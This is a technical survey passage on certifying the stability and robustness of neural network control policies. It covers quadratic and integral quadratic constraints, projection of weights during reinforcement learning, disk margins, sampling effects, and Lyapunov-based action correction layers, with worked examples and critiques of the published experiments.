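Jin and Lavaei's certificate doesn't use the network's weights, so it has to cover every policy within the same slope limits. After training, however, the weights are known exactly, and the remaining difficulty is analysing the *activation functions*, the fixed curves that turn each neuron's input into its output. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) keep the weights and replace only the activation functions with quadratic constraints. The resulting certificate applies to a single network, but it can cover a plant that is unstable on its own, and it includes a set of starting states from which the closed loop converges.

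### One neuron and its input range

Take an unstable plant with one state and a policy with one neuron:

x' = x + u, with u = −2 tanh(x).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has slope 1 at zero and levels off for large inputs, so the ratio tanh(x)/x lies between 0 and 1. The sector defined by these bounds is too wide to prove anything here, because it includes a neuron that always outputs zero and so produces no control action.

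Now suppose that |x| never exceeds r. The ratio is smallest at the ends of this range, so it lies between α = tanh(r)/r and 1. Yin and colleagues call this a *local sector*. With V = x²,

V' = 2x² − 4x tanh(x) ≤ 2(1 − 2α)x².

| Range r | Smallest ratio α | Bound on V' |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | −1.70x² |
| 1 | 0.76 | −1.05x² |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | −0.01x² |
| 3 | 0.33 | +0.67x² |

A smaller range gives a tighter sector and a faster guaranteed decay, but it certifies fewer starting states. The proof works up to r of about 1.915, where α falls to one half. In this example nothing is lost, because 1.915 is also the true edge of the region of attraction: the action there exactly cancels the plant's own push. (Shrinking the range does not help a ReLU neuron that rests at zero. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, so its ratio is 0 on one side and 1 on the other however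 small the range, and it needs other constraints.)

### From one neuron to a network

In a network with several layers, the designer chooses input ranges for the first layer only and calculates the rest. Suppose each first-layer output lies within r_j of a centre c_j. A second-layer neuron with weights y_j and bias b then has an input within Σ|y_j|r_j of Σy_j c_j + b. This calculation, called interval bound propagation, is fast but pessimistic, because it allows all first-layer neurons to reach their extremes together even though they respond to the same few state variables. With 32 first-layer neurons whose inputs lie within ±0.1, and second-layer weights of ±0.2, the second-layer input range is ±0.64.

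Yin and colleagues' first theorem concerns a linear plant in discrete time, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). Let v_i and w_i be the input and output of neuron i, and measure all signals from their values at the equilibrium, which need not be zero. The theorem asks for a positive definite matrix P and multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that V(x) = xᵀPx satisfies

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ λ_i(w_i − α_i v_i)(β_i v_i − w_i) < 0

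for all states and neuron outputs that are not all zero. This is the same construction as in the scalar example, with one multiplier for each neuron. A second set of inequalities keeps the neurons inside their ranges. If W_i is the row of weights that feeds first-layer neuron i, and r_i its chosen range, they require

W_i P⁻¹ W_iᵀ ≤ r_i².

The left-hand side is the largest value of (W_i x)² on the ellipsoid V ≤ 1. If the state is in the ellipsoid, every neuron is within its range, so all the sector bounds hold and the sum is nonnegative. V therefore decreases, and the next state is in the ellipsoid too. By induction, the ellipsoid is forward-invariant, and it lies inside the region of attraction. Jin and Lavaei's experiments do not include this second set of inequalities.

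The program minimises the trace of P to find a large ellipsoid. The designer runs it for several first-layer ranges and keeps the best result.

The proof loses some accuracy because it treats the neurons separately. Consider

x' = −x + 5 tanh(x) − 5 tanh(x),

where the two terms come from two neurons. They cancel, so the policy does nothing and the loop converges from everywhere. The sector bounds, however, allow one neuron to have the ratio 1 while the other has the ratio α. For r = 1, this pushes the state outwards with a force of up to 1.19|x|, which is more than the plant's own damping, and no certificate exists. The proof succeeds only for r below about 0.89. Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates, but large weights that partly cancel have the same effect.

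Sector bounds also allow a neuron to give different outputs for the same input at different times, which a real activation function cannot do. Yin and colleagues exclude some of this behaviour with the *off-by-one* constraint, an IQC that links successive time steps. For a tanh neuron over its full range it reads

Σ_k [(v_k − w_k) − (v_{k−1} − w_{k−1})] w_k ≥ 0,

where the sum starts from rest. To see why it holds, plot w against v − w. The result is an increasing curve, and each term of the sum is at least as large as the change in the area under it, so the total is at least the final area. Now take a component whose input stays at 1 while its output alternates between 0 and 1. It satisfies the sector bound at every step, but the sum falls by 1 each time the output jumps up, so the off-by-one constraint excludes it.

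This extra accuracy makes the program larger, because V now depends on a stored value for each neuron. For a plant with four states and a network with 64 neurons, P grows from 4 × 4, with 10 independent entries, to at least 68 × 68, with 2,346.

### Errors that the loop itself drives

The second theorem adds an unknown component Δ to the plant. Its input p is a signal inside the loop, such as a steering command, and its output q acts on the plant. Any component that satisfies a given hard IQC is allowed, which covers several common kinds of model error:

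- *Unmodelled dynamics.* If Δ is a stable linear system whose gain is at most 0.1 at every frequency, the energy of q never exceeds 0.01 times the energy of p.
- *Delay.* A delayed signal equals the original plus the deviation p(t − h) − p(t). If the loop starts from rest, the energy of this deviation is at most h² times the energy of the derivative p'. A filter that approximates the derivative turns this into an IQC.
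- *Nonlinear plant terms.* The difference between an angle and its sine has a limited slope, so the sector and off-by-one constraints for neurons apply to it as well.

If the constraint on Δ uses a filter, the ellipsoid includes the filter's state. The filter starts at zero, so the certified starting states are the slice of the ellipsoid where the filter's state is zero. Every trajectory that starts in this slice converges, but the plant's state may temporarily leave the slice.

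All these perturbations vanish at the equilibrium, because the theorem assumes that Δ produces no output when its input is zero and that any internal state of Δ starts at rest. An outside force need not vanish there. If the actuator in the single-neuron loop delivers only 90 per cent of the commanded action, the loop becomes x' = x − 1.8 tanh(x) and still converges from every starting state with |x| below 1.68. But even the full action exceeds the plant's own push by at most 0.533, so a constant outside push of 0.54 makes the state diverge from every point of the region certified without it. Yin and colleagues' theorems include no external disturbance and give no L2 gain, so an engineer who expects wind needs a further calculation.

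### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues' first example is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and motor torque limited to 0.7 newton metres. The policy has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained it with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that adds random noise to the actions and adjusts the weights to make more successful actions more likely. They removed the noise after training, and the certificate covers only the noise-free policy. They kept all biases at zero during training so that the upright position stayed an equilibrium.

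The loop contains three kinds of nonlinearity, each with its own range. The first-layer inputs must stay within ±0.1. The angle must stay within ±0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, where θ − sin θ has a slope between 0 and about 0.25. The motor's limit becomes a sector whose lower bound is 0.7 divided by the largest action the network can output in its certified range. Yin and colleagues verify that the first-layer inputs and the angle stay within their assumed ranges on the certified ellipse.

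They plot the ellipse in the plane of angle and speed but do not give its area. The ellipse cannot extend past 42 degrees, because the assumption about the sine holds only up to that angle. The motor can hold the pendulum still at angles up to about 72 degrees, where gravity's torque reaches 0.7 newton metres. The true region of attraction may therefore be much larger, and branch-and-bound verifiers, which refine their bounds where they are too loose, can often certify more of it.

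The second example is a car that follows a lane at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour. Its state consists of the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The policy again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle cannot exceed 30 degrees. An unknown linear system with a gain of at most 0.1 distorts the steering. Yin and colleagues ran the analysis with and without the off-by-one constraint:

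| | Sector bounds only | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the plant's block of P | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of that block's inverse | 320,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Relative volume of the certified region | 1 | 1.85 |
| Largest first-layer range that works | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The paper describes the determinant as proportional to the region's volume, but an ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant. The determinants differ by a factor of 3.4, so the off-by-one constraint enlarges the region by about 85 per cent, which is still a useful gain of about 17 per cent per dimension on average. The last row shows that this gain comes from tolerating much looser sectors. A tanh neuron's output-to-input ratio stays above 0.87 at the first analysis's range of 0.67, but can fall to 0.63 at the second's range of 1.4.

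A gain of 0.1 at every frequency covers a steering mechanism that turns the wheels 10 per cent too far or not far enough, but not even a one-sample delay, here 0.02 seconds, because delaying a rapidly alternating command can change it by 200 per cent. The theorem could admit such a delay through an IQC with a suitable filter, but the example does not include one.

The analysis also sets the curvature of the road to zero. During training, Yin and colleagues drew the curvature at random at each step, with bend radii as small as 200 metres. At 28 metres per second, a bend that tight requires a sideways acceleration of 3.9 metres per second squared, or 0.4 g. Curvature acts on the car as an external disturbance, and the certificate excludes it even though the policy was trained with it.

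### Keeping the weights certified during training

If no certificate exists for the finished network, the engineer has to train again and hope for a better result. The alternative is to enforce the certificate after every update. Matthew Kretchmar, Charles Anderson and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with IQCs along these lines in 2001, and Anderson and colleagues extended the idea in 2007 to *recurrent* networks, which have an internal memory. Gu, Yin and colleagues write in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021) that this earlier work confined each update to a box around the current weights and assumed a known reward function. The updates had to be small because the set of certified weights is not convex.

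Gu and colleagues also use recurrent networks, because their policies observe only part of the state. For example, a policy that observes a pendulum's angle but not its speed needs a memory of earlier angles to estimate that speed. Their controller combines linear memory equations with a layer of neurons, and the Lyapunov function depends on both the plant's state and the controller's memory.

The obstacle to a convex condition is that P and the weights are both unknown and appear multiplied together. Rewriting the inequality in terms of Q = P⁻¹ removes these products but leaves an inverse, Q⁻¹, where a linear matrix inequality needs a linear term. Gu and colleagues replace it with a tangent. For positive numbers q and p̄,

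1/q ≥ 2p̄ − p̄²q,

because the difference between the two sides is (1 − p̄q)²/q. The right-hand side is linear in q and touches the curve 1/q at q = 1/p̄. The matrix version gives a stricter condition than the original, but one that is linear in Q and the weights together. A similar tangent takes care of the neurons' multipliers.

Each round of training has two steps. First, a policy-gradient step moves the weights in the direction that should increase the reward. Then the *projection* step solves a semidefinite program to find nearby weights that satisfy the condition, with a penalty that also keeps Q close to its last value. The next round's tangent is taken at the new Q, so the weights just certified still satisfy the next condition. If the first program has a solution, all later ones do too, which allows much larger updates than in the earlier work.

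The certificate states that

|x(k)| ≤ √κ ρᵏ |x(0)|,

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P and the designer chooses ρ. Gu and colleagues use ρ = 0.98 for most of their tasks. With the car's time step of 0.02 seconds, the bound shrinks to 36 per cent of its value every second. For their two pendulum tasks they use ρ = 1. The state then stays within √κ times its starting size, but the inequality does not guarantee that it converges.

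Gu and colleagues use the full sector from 0 to 1 for every neuron, so their certificates for linear plants hold from every starting state. That sector includes neurons whose output is always zero, so the linear part of the controller must stabilize the plant by itself. A certified policy for an unstable plant is therefore always a stabilizing linear controller plus a nonlinear correction. An ordinary tanh network without a linear path from input to output cannot be certified this way, because its output is bounded and a bounded action cannot stabilize an unstable linear plant from far away. Yin and colleagues avoid this restriction by using local sectors, which certify stability only within a region.

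### Six tasks and a comparison with plain policy gradient

Gu and colleagues tested the method on a linear and a nonlinear pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link arm with a motor at its first joint, the car from Yin and colleagues' paper, and a linearised model of the ten-generator New England power grid. The baseline was the same recurrent network trained by policy gradient without the projection. They trained each policy with three random seeds, for up to 1,000 rounds of 6,000 time steps.

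With the projection, all displayed trajectories converged. For the cart, the car and the grid, the reward reached its best level after a single projection. Plain policy gradient left some trajectories diverging in every task except the car, which Gu and colleagues describe as stable without control. (More precisely, a car with a small heading error and fixed steering drifts out of its lane at a steady rate, while a falling pendulum accelerates exponentially.)

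These results support the stability claim better than the claim about learning. The projection uses the plant's exact linear model and a starting value for P from a standard method for designing linear controllers, while the baseline has neither. When the reward peaks after one projection, most of it is probably due to the model-based design. More informative baselines would have been policy gradient started from the same linear controller, or that controller without training.

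Only the nonlinear pendulum includes an uncertain component. Gu and colleagues assume that x − sin x is at most 0.41 times x for angles up to 1.4 radians, although 0.30 would be enough. Training episodes ended when the angle exceeded 0.15 radians. Within that range the sine differs from the angle by less than 0.4 per cent, so the policy learned from almost perfectly linear data.

The projection requires a known linear part and a trustworthy bound on everything else, neither of which reinforcement learning normally needs. It also slows down sharply as the network grows. The number of unknowns in the semidefinite program grows with the square of the network's size, and the time to solve it typically grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling both the neurons and the memory states makes each projection take about 64 times as long. Gu and colleagues' controllers had 16 to 20 neurons,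 and their experiments finished within tens of minutes on a 36-core machine, but the method would be impractical for a network with thousands of neurons. The projections take place only during training, so they don't slow the deployed controller.

### Certificates that admit an outside disturbance

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, add an external disturbance d to the loop. They train the controller to satisfy a dissipation inequality with a chosen supply rate. For example, the supply rate γ²|d|² − |e|² keeps the L2 gain from d to a chosen output e at or below γ. The guarantee covers finite-energy disturbances and model errors together.

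Their controller is a *recurrent implicit network*, in which a neuron's output can affect its own input:

w = φ(Dw + a),

where φ applies the activation functions, D is a matrix of weights, and a depends on the observation and the controller's memory. A computer has to solve this equation at every time step. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which D only connects earlier layers to later ones. Junnarkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which implicit networks needed fewer parameters than the kind of recurrent network that Gu and colleagues use.

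The equation must have exactly one solution. For a single neuron, w = tanh(Dw + a) has one solution for every a if D is at most 1. With D = 2 and a = 0 it has three, namely 0 and ±0.957, and the controller's action is ambiguous. For larger networks, Junnarkar and colleagues require a positive diagonal matrix Λ with

ΛD + DᵀΛ − 2Λ < 0,

which reduces to D < 1 for one neuron. They can add this condition to the semidefinite program that enforces dissipativity.

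They also replace Gu and colleagues' tangents with a change of variables from linear control design. For a fixed constraint on the plant's uncertainty, and a controller with as many memory states as the plant, the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality in the new variables. This inequality has a solution exactly when some controller of this size has a positive definite quadratic storage function that satisfies their matrix condition. The change of variables removes the tangents' approximation error but not the conservatism of the quadratic constraints.

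After each reinforcement learning update, the algorithm checks whether the new weights have a certificate. If they do, it keeps them. If not, it projects them in the new variables and takes P and the multipliers from the result. The closest point in these variables need not be close in the original weights, so a second program keeps P and the multipliers fixed and searches the weights they certify for those nearest to the update.

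#### The pendulum experiment

The first test uses a pendulum with a tenth of the friction in Yin and colleagues' example. From near the upright position it falls almost three times as fast. The controller observes only the angle. The certificate treats sin x as an unknown function whose ratio to x lies between 0 and 1, which is true for angles up to 180 degrees. Each run started within 108 degrees of upright and lasted about two seconds, and the reward at each step was exp(−u²), which favours small motor torques. Junnarkar and colleagues compared four controllers and trained each five times:

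| Controller | Stability certificate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit network with projection | Yes | Comparable to the two uncertified networks |
| Implicit network without projection | No | Highest |
| Ordinary network with two layers of 19 neurons | No | Close to the highest |
| Linear controller with projection | Yes | Lowest at the end of training |

The linear controller provides a baseline that Gu and colleagues' experiments lacked. It started from the same initial design as the certified network and went through the same kind of training, so the difference in their final rewards measures the neurons' contribution.

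The comparison with the uncertified networks is harder to interpret because the reward contains no term for the angle. A run loses reward if the pendulum passes 180 degrees or moves too fast, but a policy that only slows the fall for two seconds can still score well. The certified network must also keep the upright position stable, which may explain its slightly lower reward.

The supply rate in this example is zero, so the certificate shows that the storage function never rises, but it does not cover external forces or prove convergence. The model behind the certificate also has no torque limit, whereas the simulation limits the motor to 2 newton metres. Treating saturation as a local sector, as Yin and colleagues do, could account for this limit, but the certified region would be smaller.

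#### A rigid model for a flexible rod

The second test is a flexible metal rod fixed upright on a cart, with a small mass at the rod's tip. The certificate uses a simpler model with a rigid rod and represents the bending as an unknown component. The force on the cart passes through this component, whose gain is at most 0.1, and then through an integrator. For a total mass of about 1.2 kg, this allows an error in the cart's response of 12 per cent at 1 radian per second and more than 100 per cent above about 8 radians per second. Junnarkar and colleagues chose 0.1 so that the flexible model's frequency response lies within these limits.

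The baselines are again a linear controller with a certificate and two networks without one. The certificate bounds the L2 gain from a disturbance in the motor force to the rigid model's position and speed. The paper gives the bound as 0.99, but its printed supply rate has 0.99 where γ² should be, so the guaranteed bound is √0.99, or about 0.995. A push of finite energy therefore produces a deviation with no more energy than the push. The guarantee is weaker for a persistent push, because the output e includes the cart's position and speed but not the controller's memory. The argument that turned an L2 gain into a bound on the state in the scalar example therefore does not apply directly.

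In this example, the uncertainty block lets an engineer train on the detailed flexible model while the projection uses a rigid model with only two states. The simpler model keeps the semidefinite program small, but the approach relies on someone having checked that the bound of 0.1 covers the real rod.

### Gain and phase tolerance

Aerospace engineers usually state robustness as a *gain margin*, the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable, and a *phase margin*, the corresponding limit on shifts in timing. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that Federal Aviation Administration regulations include such margins, but that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable after a tiny simultaneous change in both gain and phase.

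A *disk margin* protects against simultaneous changes. It multiplies the action by an unknown factor from the set

(1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α,

where δ is a complex number. Its size and angle describe the change in gain and phase at a given frequency. A larger α admits larger changes, and σ determines whether the set favours increases or decreases in gain.

For example, the plant x' = x + u with the linear policy u = −2x has a largest disk margin of α = 2/3 when σ = 0. This guarantees stability if the gain changes by any factor between 0.5 and 2, or if the phase shifts by up to 37 degrees. The guarantee is cautious, because the loop actually tolerates any gain factor above 0.5 or a phase shift of up to 60 degrees. Setting σ = 1 gives a disk margin of α = 1 and exactly these limits.

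A neural policy has no fixed gain or phase, so Junnarkar and colleagues restate the condition in terms of energy. They replace δ with an unknown component that has an L2 gain below α and may be nonlinear and time-varying, which makes the new condition stronger than the classical one. The new condition takes the form of an IQC, so the methods from their dissipativity paper apply. After each training update, a semidefinite program checks whether the weights meet the required margin and, if not, projects them back into the certified set. The algorithm keeps the multiplier for the uncertain component fixed during a projection and updates it whenever the new weights pass the check directly. For a finished controller, one can search for the largest certified α by trying successive values.

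Junnarkar and colleagues apply the method to a flexible rod on a cart. They present it as a way to replace a conventional controller with one that meets the same robustness requirement, while the reward can be used for some other goal.

A disk margin describes a distortion of the controller's own action that is zero when the action is zero, so it does not cover wind. It also does not cover time delays, however short. The phase shift from a delay grows with frequency without limit, so at some frequency it falls outside any given disk of the σ = 0 type. In a linear loop, engineers handle this by checking the phase only at frequencies where the loop's amplification is close to 1. A nonlinear policy has no such fixed frequencies, so a delay needs its own IQC.

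### Policies that act at fixed intervals

A computer reads its sensors at intervals and holds each action until the next reading, so Yin et al. and Gu et al. use discrete-time models. These simplify the proofs but are approximations. In Gu et al.'s pendulum model, friction alone reduces the speed to 73.3 per cent of its value in each 0.02-second step, while the exact figure is 76.6 per cent. The certificate holds for the approximate model and covers the real pendulum only if the uncertainty block includes this difference.

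Junnarkar and colleagues assume in their proofs that the controller reacts continuously, but their simulations hold its input and output constant for 0.01 seconds at a time in the pendulum test and 0.001 seconds in the rod test.

An IQC can account for this as well. Let h be the time between readings. The difference between the true measurement y(t) and the last reading is zero at the start of each interval, and a classical inequality due to Wirtinger then gives

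∫ (y(t) − y(t_k))² dt ≤ (2h/π)² ∫ y'(t)² dt

over each interval, where t_k is the time of the last reading. The same bound holds if the integral stops partway through an interval, so the constraint is hard. Sampling thus acts like an unknown component that receives the rate of change of the measurement and has an L2 gain of at most 2h/π. For the pendulum with h = 0.01 seconds, the input is its angular speed and the gain is about 0.0064. For a policy without memory, this one block describes the effect of sampling completely. A recurrent controller needs a further constraint for the change in its memory between readings.

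## Correcting each action so that a Lyapunov function must fall

Gu and colleagues and Junnarkar and colleagues keep a policy certified by projecting its weights during training, which becomes slow for large networks. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, correct the actions instead. They first compute a Lyapunov function using a standard method from robust control. A final layer then replaces each of the network's actions with the nearest action that makes this function fall at a set rate for any disturbance within its limits. The network can have any size and any weights, because the proof depends only on the corrected action.

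### The set of admissible actions

The plant is

x' = Ax + Bu + Gw, with |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|.

The five matrices are known and constant. The disturbance w is unknown and may depend on the state, the action and time in any way that respects the bound. Control theorists call this model a *norm-bounded linear differential inclusion* because it gives a set of possible rates of change at each state instead of a single one. It also covers many nonlinear plants, since w can represent the difference between the real plant and its linear model.

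Suppose first that the policy is linear, u = Kx, and that the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx. The stability condition is V' ≤ −αV for every allowed w, where the designer chooses the rate α > 0. The bound on w is then a quadratic constraint, so the S-procedure turns the stability condition into a matrix inequality. This inequality contains products of P and K, but it becomes linear in the variables S = P⁻¹ and Y = KS. A semidefinite program can then find P together with a K that has a low cost.

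Donti and colleagues keep this V and let a network choose the actions. For any action u,

V' = 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2xᵀPGw.

Only the last term depends on w. It is largest when w points in the direction of GᵀPx and has the greatest length the bound allows. An action is therefore admissible exactly when

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2|GᵀPx| |Cx + Du| ≤ −αxᵀPx.

For a fixed state, the left-hand side is a linear function of u plus a nonnegative multiple of the length of Cx + Du. Both parts are convex, so any mixture of two admissible actions is also admissible, and every raw action has exactly one nearest admissible action. The set is never empty because it contains Kx. (The paper's Theorem 1 divides the condition by |GᵀPx|, so its formula breaks down where this is zero. The form above holds at every state.)

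If D = 0, the length no longer depends on u and the condition is a single linear inequality, ηᵀu ≤ ζ, with

η = 2BᵀPx and ζ = −xᵀ(2PA + αP)x − 2|GᵀPx| |Cx|.

If π̂(x) is the raw action, the corrected action is

π(x) = π̂(x) − max(0, (ηᵀπ̂(x) − ζ)/ηᵀη) η.

The correction changes the action only along η, so when the plant has several actuators, the network still sets the action in all directions perpendicular to η. If D is not zero, the condition is a *second-order cone constraint*, which bounds the length of a vector by a linear function, and the layer needs an iterative solver.

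### A projection with numbers

Take the unstable plant x' = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, and let V = x² and α = 1. For positive x the condition is

2x(x + u) + x² ≤ −x², or u ≤ −2x.

At x = 1, a raw action of −3 is admissible and stays unchanged. A raw action of −1.2 becomes −2, because with η = 2 and ζ = −4 the formula subtracts (−2.4 + 4)/4 × 2 = 0.8. The worst disturbance, w = 0.5, then gives x' = −0.5 and V' = −1, which is exactly the required rate.

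The controller must act more strongly when the error is in the actuator. If |w| ≤ 0.5|u| replaces the earlier bound, the condition at x = 1 becomes 2 + 2u + |u| ≤ −1, which requires u ≤ −3. If the bound were |w| ≤ |u|, the error could cancel the whole action, so no action would be admissible and the semidefinite program would have no solution.

The guarantee holds from the first training step, when the weights are still random. But the layer excludes every policy that lets V rise briefly in order to reach the equilibrium at a lower cost. V comes from a linear design and does not change as the network learns.

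### Model errors and steady pushes

The bound |Cx + Du| is zero when the state and action are zero, so w is a state-proportional disturbance. This suits the error of a linear model. For example, when a quadrotor tilts by 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees), gravity along its own vertical axis falls by about 0.11 m/s². A linear model around the level position ignores this change, but the error disappears as the craft returns to level.

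Wind does not disappear in this way. In the scalar example with u = −2x, a constant push of 0.1 holds the state at x = 0.1, where the bound allows a disturbance of only 0.05, so the guarantee of convergence to zero no longer applies. The certificate still shows that the state ends up within 0.2 of the equilibrium, because the push satisfies the bound wherever |x| ≥ 0.2 and V therefore falls there. This argument requires Cx to be large whenever the state is. If Cx contains only the quadrotor's angle and speeds, it can be zero while the craft is far from its target position, and the argument fails.

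*Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) treats the opposite case, in which a bounded disturbance acts at the control input of a two-wheeled inverted pendulum and need not vanish at the equilibrium. V then cannot fall everywhere in any neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the analysis certifies a decrease only between an inner and an outer limit.

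The bound fits one of Donti and colleagues' test plants poorly. In their *microgrid*, a small local power network, w is the difference between the power users demand and the power solar panels supply. They choose C at random, reasoning that this difference is correlated with the state, but correlation doesn't guarantee that w stays within the bound. A cloud can cut the solar output while voltage and frequency are normal. Then |Cx| = 0, so the bound allows no disturbance.

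### A version for finite-energy disturbances

Donti and colleagues also derive an *H-infinity* version, named after the norm that measures the L2 gain of a linear system. It uses a linear plant and any finite-energy disturbance. If Q and R weight the squared state and squared action in the cost, every action must satisfy

V' + αV + σ(xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²|w|²) ≤ 0 for all w,

where σ is a positive multiplier. No limit applies to w at any single moment, but the term −γ²|w|² eventually outweighs its effect on V'. The worst value is w = GᵀPx/(σγ²). Substituting it gives a quadratic inequality in u, and the admissible actions form an ellipsoid.

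Integrating the condition gives

∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt ≤ γ²∫|w|² dt + V(x(0))/σ.

The disturbance's energy therefore limits the total cost. This version guarantees convergence at rate α only when there is no disturbance, while the state-proportional version guarantees it under every allowed disturbance.

For the scalar plant x' = x + u + w with Q = R = α = σ = 1 and γ = 2, the function V = 5x² works. At x = 1, the admissible actions lie between about −6.66 and −3.34. A raw action of −9 is corrected to about −6.66 because the condition now includes a penalty on the action. The earlier condition, u ≤ −2x, did not limit how strong the action could be.

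Like Jin and Lavaei's inequality, this one covers persistent disturbances if one applies it before integrating. If |w| never exceeds W, a loop that starts from rest always keeps V at or below σγ²W²/α, which in the example means |x| ≤ 0.9W. Donti and colleagues claim only the L2 gain, but their condition also covers a steady wind on a linear plant.

### Tests with an adversarial disturbance

The main experiments use a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the microgrid, and two randomly generated plants with five states and three actions. Each episode lasts 200 time steps, or 2 to 10 seconds. The raw action is always Kx plus a network's output, where K is the robust linear controller.

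Donti and colleagues trained this policy with two methods, each with and without the projection. The first, a *planner*, used the true equations and adjusted the weights by gradient descent. The second was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use the equations. The baselines included the robust linear controller and robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against a second learner that chooses disturbances.

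For the worst-case test, a separate network generated the disturbance for each policy. Every 10 time steps, gradient descent adjusted this network to maximise the policy's loss over the next 40 steps, within the allowed bound. The table gives the average loss over 50 episodes, first under ordinary conditions and then under attack. Lower is better, and "unstable" means a loss orders of magnitude larger than the other methods' losses.

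| Plant | PPO | Planner | RARL | Robust linear | Projected PPO | Projected planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 16 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 33 / 2321 | 69 / 1111 |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 15 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 80 / 1669 | 69 / 1855 |
| Cart and pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 3.6 / unstable | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 9.7 / 50.0 |
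| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 2.5 / 545.7 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 11.0 / 25.7 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.60 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.61 / 7.68 |

A linear controller designed without regard to disturbances became unstable under attack on all five plants. A robust form of model-predictive control, which solves a new design problem at each state, performed much like the robust linear controller except on the quadrotor, where it became unstable. Donti and colleagues attribute that failure to numerical problems.

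Both projected policies stayed stable throughout training and testing. Under ordinary conditions, projected PPO had a loss between 16 and 87 per cent lower than the robust linear controller's.

The results under attack were more mixed. On the microgrid, the projected policies had eight to nine times the loss of the robust linear controller, and a higher loss than RARL, which has no certificate. The certificate makes V shrink, which limits the part of the loss that depends on the state. The part that depends on the action has no such limit, because arbitrarily strong actions can be admissible. This may explain the large losses, but Donti and colleagues do not report the two parts separately.

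RARL stayed stable on three plants under disturbances found by gradient descent, but that search may have missed worse ones. For the projected policies, the proof guarantees that V falls as long as its assumptions hold, even if a better attack raises the loss.

Donti and colleagues also tested a *polytopic* plant, whose matrices A and B vary over time within the range spanned by three known pairs. An action must satisfy one linear inequality for each pair. The results resemble those above. PPO, the planner and RARL became unstable under attack, while the projected policies had losses of 16.1 and 21.9, compared with 43.3 for the robust linear controller.

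The H-infinity experiment gives no evidence in favour of projection. No method became unstable, and PPO without projection had a lower loss than projected PPO, both without an attack (114 against 125) and under attack (143 against 158). The limit on the disturbance fell from about 8 to 1 during each episode and did not grow with the state. Such a disturbance can move the state of a stable linear loop but cannot make it diverge, so the test was unlikely to expose an unstable policy. Donti and colleagues also did not measure the L2 gain, on which this version guarantees a bound.

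### Limits of the worst-case argument

Because the admissibility condition holds for every allowed w at every instant, V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt)V(x(0)) for any disturbance within the bound, even one chosen by an adversary. This guarantee requires the true plant to stay inside the modelled set. In the scalar example with u = −2x, a disturbance of 1.2x gives x' = 0.2x, and the state grows without limit.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) states the general rule that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on the model error. The guarantee is certain if the bound is hard, and if the bound holds with a given probability, so does the guarantee. Donti and colleagues' bounds for the cart and the quadrotor are weaker than either kind, because the researchers fitted C and D on a grid with 50 points per variable and did not check the error between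 grid points. They acknowledge that the bounds may be slightly inexact.

The fitted bounds also hold only near the equilibrium. For the cart, the angle must stay within 0.2 radians and the force within ±10. The main text relies on a sublevel set of V that contains the starting states and lies inside this region. The appendix uses a rougher procedure that runs an ordinary linear controller from 50 starting states and draws a box around every state it visits. The inverse of P would give a direct check, as it does for Yin and colleagues' neuron ranges. The force limit needs separate treatment because the projection does not enforce it.

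#### Actuators with limited strength

An admissible action always exists only because the theory allows actions of any size. If the actuator in the scalar example is limited to |u| ≤ 1, the condition u ≤ −2x has no solution for x above 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.67, full force still makes V fall, but more slowly than required. Above 0.67, the worst disturbance drives the state away from the origin, and above 1 the state diverges even without a disturbance.

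An engineer can restore the guarantee by restricting starting states to a sublevel set on which Kx respects the actuator's limits. Kx is then an allowed action at every state in the set, so the layer can project onto the actions that satisfy both the Lyapunov condition and the limits. In the example, this set is |x| ≤ 0.5.

Other papers handle the conflict differently. The theorem in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) assumes that a suitable action always exists, though the paper lists input limits as one reason none may exist. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the Lyapunov condition just enough for the actuator to meet it. The controller can then always find an action, but V may fall too slowly or even rise.

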